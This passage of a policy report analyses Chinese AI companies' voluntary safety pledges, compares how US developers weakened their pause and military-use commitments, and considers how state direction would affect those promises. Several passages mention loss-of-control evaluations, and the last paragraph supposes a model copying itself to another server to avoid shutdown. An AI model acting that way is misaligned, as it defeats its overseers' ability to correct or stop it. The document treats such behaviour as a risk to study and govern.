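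Chinese developers reasonably counter that open models also help defenders. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that security teams can inspect an open model, adapt it and run it on their own systems. Moonshot makes the same case, citing old software that rarely gets a security review. A hospital with outdated systems may well find flaws that it could not previously afford to look for. But it would still have to fix them, and a single unfixed flaw is enough for an attacker.

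Beijing has strong reasons to keep model weights openly available. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains that American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips, and that open release partly makes up for the missing hardware by letting developers everywhere improve Chinese models.

The October draft reflects this. A commerce ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that companies releasing AI technology as open source would get automatic licences almost as soon as they file. That is far milder than the limits on foreign downloads the ministry reportedly discussed in the summer. The controls also would not cover apps and online services, so foreign customers could keep using restricted models through them.

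Much depends on how officials define AI-driven malware generation. Chinese law allows companies to export a restricted technology with a licence but bans the export of a prohibited one. If officials decided that the term covers a general model able to write working exploits, they could in effect ban the release of its weights. That would be a binding stop rule for one severe risk, which the Alliance Commitments never included. If they applied the term only to purpose-built hacking tools, the ban would not cover a model like K3.1 Pro.

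The draft could even encourage companies to release models sooner. In MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the commerce and science ministries exclude technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so a model published before the new catalogue takes effect would fall outside it. In the meantime, companies have to register certain exports of the listed technologies, including licences for use abroad, but registration is not a request for permission. Moonshot planned to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November, eleven days before the end of the public consultation.

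## What has happened to such pledges under pressure elsewhere?

American companies have a mixed record even on safety promises that require little of them. By July 2026, four of the leading companies had weakened or dropped a much more demanding promise to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. American pledges are older and much better documented than Chinese ones, so they are the best available evidence of how pressure from rivals and governments can affect promises that no law enforces.

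### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Their promises included red-teaming, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting on what their models can do, but they did not promise to stop work on a dangerous model. In that respect the pledge is closer to the Alliance Commitments than to the Seoul text.

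Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers answered every question for all sixteen companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. A score of zero means the team found no adequate public evidence, but it does not prove that the company broke its word, since only one of the eight commitments was about publishing anything.

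The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13.

| White House commitment | Average score | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and labelling of AI content | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 0 |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% | 0 |
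| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |

The paper gives two averages for weight security, and the gap between them matches the difference in Palantir's score, which is zero in one count and full marks in the other. Weight security is the weakest area by either average. Reasonable secrecy explains some of the low scores, because describing defences in detail helps thieves. But secrecy can't explain the low score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, since such rewards work only if people know about them.

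The watermarking score overstates what the companies did, because half of them made no audio or image models and most of those passed without doing anything. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk the pledge lists, including biological weapons and models that copy themselves.

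Vague wording made the scoring harder. Meta got a point under a commitment to "protecting children" for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues doubted whether promises this general mean much. They recommended precise commitments suited to each company's business, with a public report on each commitment perhaps six months after signing. They pointed out that without such reports, nobody can tell whether the companies did anything they would not have done anyway.

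CAICT's July 2025 disclosures came closer to this than anything the White House arranged. If CAICT had broken them down by company, someone could have scored the Alliance Commitments in the same way.

The three companies that scored highest on the White House pledge all later retreated from promises to pause. The pledge included only promises they could keep without giving up a model, so a high score was a poor guide to whether their commitments would last.

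### When rivals don't stop

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers said that OpenAI had left itself room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Anthropic's own documents, however, clearly show the change in its pledge.

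In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build a model but could not yet meet the safety requirements for that level of capability. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that even the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency". From the second version on, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

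On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, from what it thinks the whole industry should do, such as protecting model weights well enough to stop most state-backed thieves. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the industry-wide recommendations. It also promised a public list of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

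Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for easing its safety restrictions. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

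Anthropic's announcement (2026) also gave practical reasons. Its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Even a long laboratory trial that it supported gave ambiguous results. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation. A company acting alone might also be unable to achieve the strictest security.

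The blogger thezvi replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old promise when deciding whether to support the company. He quoted Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He also argued that the change went well beyond the old exception, which applied when a rival had already crossed a threshold, because Anthropic was now willing to cross one first.

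Even most critics did not want Anthropic to keep the policy. Thezvi thought it more honest to drop the promise openly than to break it later. Williams and Freund came to a similar view, partly because a company that must pause when its model reaches a threshold has a reason to deny that the model has reached it. They still worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse, and that Anthropic would largely be evaluating its own work.

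The old policy did change Anthropic's behavior. The company credits it with the safeguards against biological and chemical misuse that it switched on in May 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost. Anthropic kept the promise while doing so was manageable, then withdrew the more demanding part before any model had forced it to choose whether to comply. A promise can therefore fail without being broken. In withdrawing that part, the company conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

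Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. An American pause would therefore depend partly on Chinese companies, and outsiders cannot verify those companies' current promises.

### When the government is the customer

Companies also gave up limits on military use, with much less argument. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026 and sought defence partnerships. The prospect of contracts was probably enough to persuade them, and a company can lift such a ban by editing its terms of use.

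Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth $200 million in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon then demanded the right to any lawful use of Anthropic's models, but Anthropic kept its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

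On 26 February 2026, two days after dropping its pause promise, Anthropic refused to remove its safeguards for the Pentagon. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), said the Pentagon had threatened to remove the company from its systems, label it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to force it to comply. Within days, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon applied the label and announced a deal with OpenAI.

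Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation and blocked the government-wide ban. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). But a Pentagon official soon said that the company was still a designated risk for the military and its suppliers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

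In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that an "overly constrained" model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority thus agreed that a developer's safety limits could be a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to agree.

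### Why Anthropic could refuse, and what it cost

Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Pentagon contracts had never included the two uses, so the company could present the government as the side that wanted to change the terms. It could also publish its refusal, and newspapers covered the dispute for months. Anthropic won at least a partial victory in court against the executive branch.

Most importantly, the company had other customers. It argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the designation covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts and left the vast majority of its customers unaffected.

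Anthropic still lost the contract and says that the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. It had an interest in stressing the damage in court, but it also warned investors in its share prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases or not buy at all (described in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

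The refusal also did little to limit what the Pentagon could get elsewhere, since OpenAI and xAI had accepted its demands, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. Anthropic also could not fully see how the military used the models it had already supplied. When journalists asked Amodei about a strike in the war with Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the system had been used, but maintained that the use was within the company's limits because a human had made the final decision.

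Anthropic refused to give in to the Pentagon in the same week that it dropped its promise to pause development. The most likely explanation is that keeping the two promises carried very different risks. By refusing the Pentagon, Anthropic risked losing a large customer and a lot of goodwill, but it could keep building models as fast as its rivals. With a long pause, it could have lost its place among the leading developers. Thezvi sees more reason for hope in a company taking a particular stand now than in one promising to take a stand later.

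### What applies to Chinese companies

The lesson about competition applies almost unchanged, since Zhipu also has close rivals that would probably carry on if it paused. A company slightly behind the leaders also has an excuse they lack, because it can usually say that someone else has already released something as dangerous. Moonshot's limit on hacking ability is based on that comparison. The Seoul promise to stop makes no exception for what rivals do, but the four American companies that retreated had also signed it, and Zhipu could cite them as a precedent.

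A retreat by a Chinese company would be much harder to see. Critics could compare Anthropic's old and new policies line by line because both were public. If Zhipu has an internal threshold and raises it next year, outsiders will have no earlier version to compare with the new one.

The Pentagon dispute is a much weaker guide. Neither the Seoul text nor the Alliance text names a use that a company must refuse, so a Chinese signatory would have no published limit to defend. It could hardly rely on the courts either, because China's Administrative Litigation Law lets companies sue government bodies but excludes acts of state in areas such as national defence. The domestic press would be unlikely to side with the company against the military. Foreign customers might give Zhipu some independence, but the authorities that license its chatbot at home could hurt it far more than losing a contract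 would.

Anthropic's main rivals, however, accepted the Pentagon's terms, so its refusal was not the American norm. Anthropic also faced a threat of legal compulsion from its own government. A Chinese company under the same kind of pressure would start from a weaker position.

Governments can also push companies towards restraint. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its new model, Fable 5, within days of its release, citing national security. Anthropic's own policy had not prevented the release. Chinese regulators can also suspend a public AI service. They could enforce a limit on Zhipu and all its domestic rivals at once, which would remove the main reason Anthropic gave for abandoning its promise.

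## How far does the Chinese state already direct these companies?

The Chinese state owns two of the seventeen original signatories of the Alliance Commitments and has smaller stakes in several others, including Zhipu. It influences all seventeen through money, contracts and regulation, and it gives some of them specific tasks. But there is little sign that officials routinely decide which models the companies train or release, and no good public evidence of a national project to build human-level AI.

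### Four degrees of direction

A safety promise depends on who makes the decision it covers, so it helps to separate four degrees of state direction.

| Degree | Who sets the goals | Who decides on training and release | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Steering by funds, procurement and regulation | The company | The company, within the law | State shareholders, government contracts, licences |
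| 2. Assigned missions | The state, for particular projects | The company | Announced tasks, such as making models run on Chinese chips |
| 3. State control inside a surviving firm | The state | Officials | Releases that stop or slow down without a commercial reason |
| 4. One state laboratory | The state | Officials | Senior researchers and computing power leaving several companies at once |

A programme counts as state-directed from degree 3 upward. When a regulator blocks one dangerous product, that is degree 1, because the company still chooses what to build next. By this test, the American order to suspend Fable 5 was also degree 1. A company can be at different degrees for different projects, as Huawei probably is.

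### The new whole-nation system

The "whole-nation system" (举国体制) originally referred to the projects that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964, a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and a satellite in 1970. A special committee under Premier Zhou Enlai could order ministries, factories and research institutes to supply people and equipment. This arrangement was close to degree 4, and China had no private technology companies at the time.

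In 2019 the party leadership called for a "new" whole-nation system (新型举国体制) to develop core technologies, this time in a market economy. A reform commission chaired by Xi Jinping approved a policy document on the system in September 2022. The state still chooses the technologies and concentrates resources on them, but companies do much of the work and sell the results.

The current five-year plan (2026–2030) describes two ways of doing this. In the first, "unveiling the list" (揭榜挂帅), officials publish a technical problem and teams compete for the job of solving it. In the second, "horse racing" (赛马), several teams work on the same problem in parallel. The government also promises to give companies that lead national projects more say over the technical approach, their partners and the budget. All of these measures count as degree 2.

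Other parts of the plan would be more useful to a government that wanted to go further. National laboratories are to lead major state research tasks, officials are to improve "special" arrangements for assigning talent to those tasks, and a nationwide system is to monitor and schedule computing power. A single state AI laboratory would need these tools, although the government does not propose one in the plan.

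The government treats chips and AI differently. It promises "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in six fields: integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The CPC Central Committee (2025) had named the same six in its recommendations for the plan. AI appears instead in the next passage, with quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy, as a field for "strategic deployment".

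American export controls help explain why the plan prioritizes chips. DigiChina's *Forum* points out that this is the first five-year plan since the controls began. China can already make competitive models, but not yet the best chips.

State direction is at its strongest in chipmaking. A national chip investment fund, started in 2014, raised 344 billion yuan for its third phase in 2024. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to make the most advanced chips. Huawei helped coordinate a network of companies and state institutes, and some recruits worked under false names. The prototype had not yet produced a working chip.

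In AI, the state has mostly assigned narrower missions. Between 2017 and 2019, the science ministry named companies to lead national "open innovation platforms" in particular fields, such as Baidu in self-driving cars, Tencent in medical imaging and iFlytek in speech. Eight of the seventeen original signatories were among them. The companies gained prestige and official support but kept control of their products.

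### Who owns Zhipu?

State investors put a lot of money into Zhipu in 2025, when the company badly needed it. Caixin Global's *China’s Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025) shows five cities investing within about four months. Global Neighbours' *China’s Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* gives most of the amounts, and DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* names the two Shanghai investors.

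| Date | Investors | Amount in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Hangzhou state investors and others | More than 1 billion |
| March 2025 | Zhuhai Huafa Group | 500 million |
| March 2025 | Chengdu High-Tech Zone | 300 million |
| April 2025 | Beijing's AI industry fund | 200 million |
| July 2025 | Pudong Venture Capital and Zhangjiang Group, Shanghai | 1 billion |

The five cities' money totals about 3 billion yuan, or $420 million. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu had revenue of 191 million yuan and spent 1.6 billion yuan on research and development. It was using about 327 million yuan of cash a month, so the cities' money would have lasted about nine months.

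The five cities supplied over a third of everything Zhipu raised before it listed, if all their money went into the parent company. This share is based on the total Zhipu gave prospective shareholders in late 2025, which was just over 8.36 billion yuan in eight rounds. DIGITIMES had put the total at more than 16 billion yuan that April, but Zhipu's figure is more reliable because the company could be held liable for a false one.

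Their share of the ownership is much smaller, because late investors pay more for each share. DIGITIMES reported that Zhipu's valuation had passed 20 billion yuan by September 2024. At that valuation or higher, 3 billion yuan would buy at most about 13 percent of the company. This estimate leaves out older state holdings, such as that of a development company in Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district, and state money that private managers invest. Legend Capital, for instance, invested in Zhipu in 2023 through a fund backed by the national social security fund.

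Zhipu's founders and their associates have much more power over the company. Before the listing, a group of shareholders who had agreed to vote together held 33.03 percent. The new shares diluted this to about 30 percent. etnet's *Company Information* lists the chairman, Liu Debing, as the largest shareholder, with 20.82 percent.

Zhipu's listing in January 2026 also weakened the state funds' formal position. It ended early investors' special rights, including the right to make the company buy back their shares, and the funds now have ordinary votes. A city government can still put pressure on a company in many other ways, but it cannot outvote Zhipu's founders on whether to release a model.

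The five cities also want different things and compete for the same company, so the state is unlikely to direct it through them. Chengdu meant its investment to give Sichuan province its first major AI model, and other cities presumably hoped for offices, jobs and tax revenue too.

The central government has more leverage over Zhipu's next source of money. In June 2026 the company said it would apply to list in Shanghai as well, according to RTHK's *Zhipu joins Shanghai listing race as AI appetite booms* (2026). Lockett's *China’s Star IPOs are carrot to Beijing’s stick* argues that officials can use such listings to persuade Chinese investors to keep their savings at home. The listing could therefore help Beijing as well as Zhipu, but Zhipu has a strong reason not to annoy the authorities while it waits for approval.

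### State customers and national funds

Zhipu sells to government bodies, businesses and individuals. One of its products helps cities monitor bus traffic and predict arrival times. Its largest customer accounted for only 11 percent of revenue in the first half of 2025, and its top five for 40 percent. Several public bodies together may still matter a great deal, particularly if they follow the same procurement guidance.

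In the same period, about 85 percent of Zhipu's revenue came from models installed on customers' own machines. State customers with sensitive data are likely to prefer this arrangement, which reduces Zhipu's control over how they use its models.

A national state AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan began work in 2025. It also invests outside large language models. iTiger's *Hangzhou's "Six Little Dragons" See Another IPO Emerge* reports that the fund led a round of several hundred million yuan in a robot maker that had earlier raised money from funds affiliated with China Telecom.

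Most of the leading developers depend on private money. WireScreen's *China and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of who owns them, describes the boom as controlled by founders and financed by big technology companies. State bodies sometimes take very small stakes in these companies' subsidiaries. One has held 1 percent of a ByteDance unit since 2021, with a seat on its board, although the main purpose seems to be control of online content.

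### Where the signatories stand

China Mobile and China Telecom are the clearest cases of state influence. The central government owns both companies, and the party appoints their top executives. China Telecom said in 2024 that it had trained a large model entirely on Chinese chips, which served national policy whether or not it helped the company's profits. Officials could move either company to degree 3 by instructing its management, without a new law.

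Neither makes one of China's best models, so control over their releases would matter little for frontier AI. Their data centres matter more, because a government that wanted to concentrate computing power could start with companies it already owns.

DeepSeek is harder to classify. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged it to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, but that it ran into technical problems and went back to Nvidia for training. If the report is right, officials tried to influence how a private company trained its main model, which is close to a mission. But DeepSeek could evidently switch back when training on Huawei's chips did not work.

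| Signatory | Likely degree in 2025 and 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 1 | Minority state investors, public customers, founder control |
| Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent | 1, with older missions in particular fields | Private control, national innovation platforms |
| ByteDance | 1 | Private control, small state stake in a subsidiary |
| DeepSeek | 1, possibly 2 | Reported pressure to train on Huawei chips |
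| iFlytek | 1 or 2 | China Mobile is a major shareholder; national platform for speech |
| Huawei | 2 for chips, 1 for its models | Reported role in the Shenzhen project |
| China Mobile, China Telecom | 2, with 3 available at any time | State ownership, appointed executives |

These placements rest on public information, which covers ownership better than it covers private conversations between officials and executives. Chinese companies must allow party organisations to operate inside them, which gives officials a channel to management but does not show how often they use it. Secrecy law would also stop a company from disclosing classified work, so an assigned mission could exist without appearing in any public document.

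Even so, the companies' behaviour fits degrees 1 and 2 better than degree 3. Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek compete for the same customers and publish weights that anyone can use, including the American military. A government that controlled their releases might still allow open weights, which also serve Beijing's interests, but it would have little reason to pay for so much duplicated training. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) uses the term "managed pluralism", which suits a system in which many developers compete within limits the state sets.

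### American allegations of military ties

On 16 January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries on its Entity List, which bars companies from buying certain American goods and technology without a licence. The department said they were advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. It later told investors it did not depend on any of the restricted items and expected no serious effect on its business.

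The department gave a brief reason but published no detailed evidence, so outsiders cannot judge the claim. The listing may have made Zhipu more dependent on the Chinese state, because it scared off some foreign partners just as the company was trying to raise money. The five cities invested over the next six months, though they might well have done so without the listing.

American officials have made similar claims about other signatories:

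- In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent to its list of "Chinese military companies", which already included Huawei, China Mobile and China Telecom. Tencent called this a mistake and said it was not a military supplier.
- In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. DeepSeek did not respond.
- In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo accusing Alibaba of helping the Chinese military to target the United States. Alibaba denied it.

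A company can get the Pentagon's label without selling anything to the army. Under the law behind the list, affiliation with MIIT can be enough for a company to count as a contributor to "military-civil fusion". MIIT also guides the alliance behind the domestic pledge.

Military use is also a poor measure of state direction. The Pentagon buys AI from American companies that still decide which models to build and when to release them. Armies can use open-weight models from companies their governments don't direct, as Chinese military researchers did when they built a tool on Meta's Llama.

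### Is there a national project to build human-level AI?

The best-known claim that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 the commission recommended an American programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but it offered little evidence that China had an equivalent.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue more carefully that the Chinese state is seriously pursuing general intelligence, partly by routes other than large language models, such as brain-inspired systems and robots that learn from the physical world. They point to Wuhan, where state institutes and companies are working on this together. Their evidence shows real state support for the research, but a local programme like this is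 much smaller than a national project.

The five-year plan gives them some support. In it, the government promises to "explore" paths to general AI (通用人工智能) and to assess the case for building extremely large computing clusters. But officials also use the Chinese term for general-purpose models like those that already exist. The passage sets no date, budget or lead institution, and it calls for computing facilities to be built and run on market lines.

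Nearly all the official targets are about using AI. In its 2025 "AI+" policy, the State Council aimed for more than 70 percent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. In September 2026, MIIT set out to spread AI coding tools to more than 20,000 large software companies by 2028, according to *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026). Shortly before December, an official from the economic planning agency named mining, work at height and disaster response as the agency's priorities, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). The country already had more than 30 national bases for testing AI applications.

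Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, also emphasises self-reliance and the spread of AI through the economy, and expects planners to back robots heavily. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge University, argued in 2025 that talk of China racing to build general intelligence was largely an American invention, and that such talk was dangerous because it could start a race.

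State media present the developers as part of a national effort. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the party newspaper Global Times, calls Moonshot's Kimi K3 a member of the "China team". But Moonshot had just released that model for anyone to download, which a secret state programme would be unlikely to do.

The state could have a secret frontier AI project alongside its public adoption targets. The Shenzhen chip project ran for years before Reuters described it, so the lack of reports about an AI equivalent is weaker evidence than it might seem. But an AI project would be harder to hide in some respects, because it would need a very large number of advanced chips, which China is short of, and probably many of the well-known researchers who still work at Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and their rivals. If the state had taken a large share of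 either, the companies would have struggled to release strong models as quickly as they did in 2026.

So there is probably no national project of this kind at present. It is much harder to know whether officials have a contingency plan for one, because a plan needs no chips and very few people. The government could also change its mind quickly if it came to see human-level AI as close, or if the United States started such a project first. It could build on the national laboratories, the two telecoms companies' data centres and recent experience in Shenzhen of getting rival organisations to work together in secret.

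## Which promises would survive a state-directed programme?

If the Chinese state took over frontier development, the companies' security work would probably become stricter and much of their internal testing would continue, but most public disclosure would end. The promise to stop is harder to predict because it would depend on whether officials feared a particular danger or wanted the capability behind it. Most of this is inference, because China is not known to have such a programme and the pledges were not written for one.

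### Who would still be bound?

The Seoul signatories made promises about their own decisions. If officials made those decisions inside a surviving company (degree 3), Zhipu would still be a signatory and its engineers would still train the models. A model that exceeded Zhipu's threshold would break the company's promise, even though its managers would no longer have the power to keep that promise. A single state laboratory (degree 4) would not be a signatory, and Zhipu would keep its promise because it would have no frontier model to stop.

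The 2025 Framework might apply more directly to a state laboratory. Its "we" refers to the members of CnAISDA, which include Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and a government could well build a national laboratory around them. The first commitment covers safety work "within the enterprise" in the English version, but the Chinese version has only "internally" (内部), which fits a laboratory just as well. The laboratory's directors would therefore inherit the Framework, which contains no promise to stop.

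| Degree of state direction | Who decides | Who can see a breach | Who can punish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Steering | The company | Its staff, CAICT in part, and anyone who tests a released model | Regulators if it also broke a law; otherwise customers and investors |
| 2. Assigned missions | The company, under a deadline or target from the state | The same people, plus the ministry that set the mission | The ministry, by withdrawing money or status |
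| 3. State control inside a firm | Officials | Staff and officials; outsiders only if the model comes out | The officials' superiors |
| 4. One state laboratory | Officials | Laboratory staff and officials | The political leadership |

The penalties become much heavier further down the table. A company that breaks the Alliance Commitments risks some bad publicity, whereas an official who ignores an order could lose his career or go to prison. But his superiors would punish him for disobeying them, including by running a test they had told him to skip.

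### Promises the state would want kept

Data and infrastructure security is the most likely of the six promises to survive. Much of it is already law, and a government that considered a model vital to national security would want to protect the weights from foreign spies. It would probably demand far more than the companies promised, such as background checks, isolated networks and limits on travel.

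The commitment on customers' privacy is the exception. The companies promised to allow access to business secrets and users' files only with authorisation (仅在授权下访问), but did not say whose. A security agency with a legal order would have authorisation, so officials could read a customer's files without the company breaking its promise.

Safety teams would probably survive too, since officials would need someone to tell them whether a model works and whether they can control it. The teams' independence is less likely to survive. At degree 1, a safety engineer at Zhipu who disagrees with a release can resign and join a competitor, or talk to a journalist at some risk. At degree 4, there is no domestic competitor to join, and talking to a journalist might mean disclosing a state secret.

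Testing would continue for the same reason, but the promise to test might stop applying. Under the Alliance Commitments, companies promise to red-team a model before they release or update it. A secret programme might never release its best model, and could use it for years to write code or design weapons without triggering that promise. The Seoul text covers more because it includes risk assessment before and during training, though only "as appropriate".

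The purpose of a test could also change. A company tests whether its model can break into networks so that a high score can serve as a warning, but a programme with military goals might treat that score as progress.

### Thresholds and the promise to stop

Whether officials would stop a model probably depends on the danger.

Officials running a state programme would have little reason to want a model that escapes their control. They would also not want one that helps a stranger make a pathogen, but they could deal with that by keeping the weights secret, without giving up the model. Cyberattacks are the difficult case, because states use them. Officials might refuse to publish a model that is very good at hacking and keep training it to get better. The Seoul promise covers both development and deployment, so they would be keeping only the deployment half.

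A state programme could use existing thresholds instead of inventing its own. The risk framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 has "yellow lines", which call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines", which can lead to restrictions on further development or release. Zhang and colleagues describe one of the red lines for biology as lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful agents. Shanghai AI Laboratory is state-backed, so a state programme might adopt these lines more readily than the commitments made in Seoul, though it could also drop them without telling anyone.

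### Disclosure and foreign contacts

Public disclosure would suffer most, just as it is improving. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Tencent recently became the first major Chinese AI company to publish a report with independent evaluations of frontier risks, an 81-page document on its Hy4 model. DeepSeek commissioned outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. A Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic components of a loss of control were already present and measurable.

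Researchers could not run that last kind of study on a model they cannot download. At degree 3, officials might still allow reports on commercial products, because those reports help companies win customers abroad. There would be no commercial reason to describe an unreleased model, and secrecy law would give staff a strong reason not to.

International cooperation would continue through bodies other than the companies. The state favours the global discussions that companies promised to join in the 2025 Framework. AI Frontiers describes CnAISDA as mainly a platform for engagement abroad, and notes that its founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. In October 2025, however, CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget.

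Contact between engineers would probably disappear. A Zhipu researcher can now show a foreign colleague how a test for deception works, but a state programme might classify that test. Governments could exchange some of the same information. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that after the September 2026 summit in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. Such a channel is more useful at degree 4 than at degree 1, because news of an accident at a secret laboratory would have no other way to reach the outside world.

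The table gives the likely result for each promise. The columns for degrees 1 and 2 are based partly on what companies do now, while those for degrees 3 and 4 are inference.

| Promise | Does the state want it? | Degrees 1 and 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Yes, if it reports to officials | Continues | Continues, with less independence | A new team in the laboratory |
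| Pre-release testing | Yes, though sometimes to measure progress | Continues, mostly unpublished | Continues, but unreleased models fall outside the Alliance promise | Continues as internal practice |
| Thresholds and stopping | Yes for loss of control; only partly for cyberattack | Company decides; no published threshold from Zhipu | Officials can enforce a limit or waive it | The same, with no signatory to hold to it |
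| Data and infrastructure security | Strongly, except for privacy from the state | Continues; law requires much of it | Stricter | Strictest |
| Public disclosure | When it helps sales or diplomacy | Improving from a low level | Limited to commercial products | Almost none |
| International cooperation | Yes, through official channels | Companies and experts take part | Officials choose what to share | Government contacts only |

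### The cyberattack example again

In the earlier example, a company about to publish a model's weights found that twelve of twenty novices could break into a practice network with the model's help, compared with two of twenty without it.

At degree 1, nothing changes, and the company applies its own threshold if it has one. Officials might still intervene through export controls if the final version of the October 2026 draft covers general models that can write attack code.

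At degree 2, suppose a ministry has asked the company to show by the end of the month that its model runs well on Chinese chips. The company can do this on its own servers and delay releasing the weights, so the request doesn't have to conflict with the stop promise. But if the ministry wants the model in as many factories and foreign start-ups as possible, the two do conflict, and keeping the promise would risk the company's standing with the ministry as well as its sales.

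At degree 3, the result goes to officials, who might find it easier than the company would to hold back the weights because they wouldn't lose customers to Alibaba over a late release. But they might also pass the model to a security agency that has been looking for this ability. That would still be deployment in the ordinary sense. If the agency's use took the risk above Zhipu's threshold, Zhipu would have broken its Seoul promise, but the public would see only a delayed release.

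At degree 4, there is no company and no planned release. The laboratory may run the same trial with forty recruits, report twelve successes to its superiors as good news, and set a target of eighteen for the next model. Outsiders never get the weights, which is safer than open release. But the model keeps becoming more dangerous, and neither pledge contains a provision to stop this.

The outcome might be quite different if the test found the model copying itself to another server to avoid being shut down. Officials would have no use for that behaviour. They could immediately halt training across the country, which no company can do.

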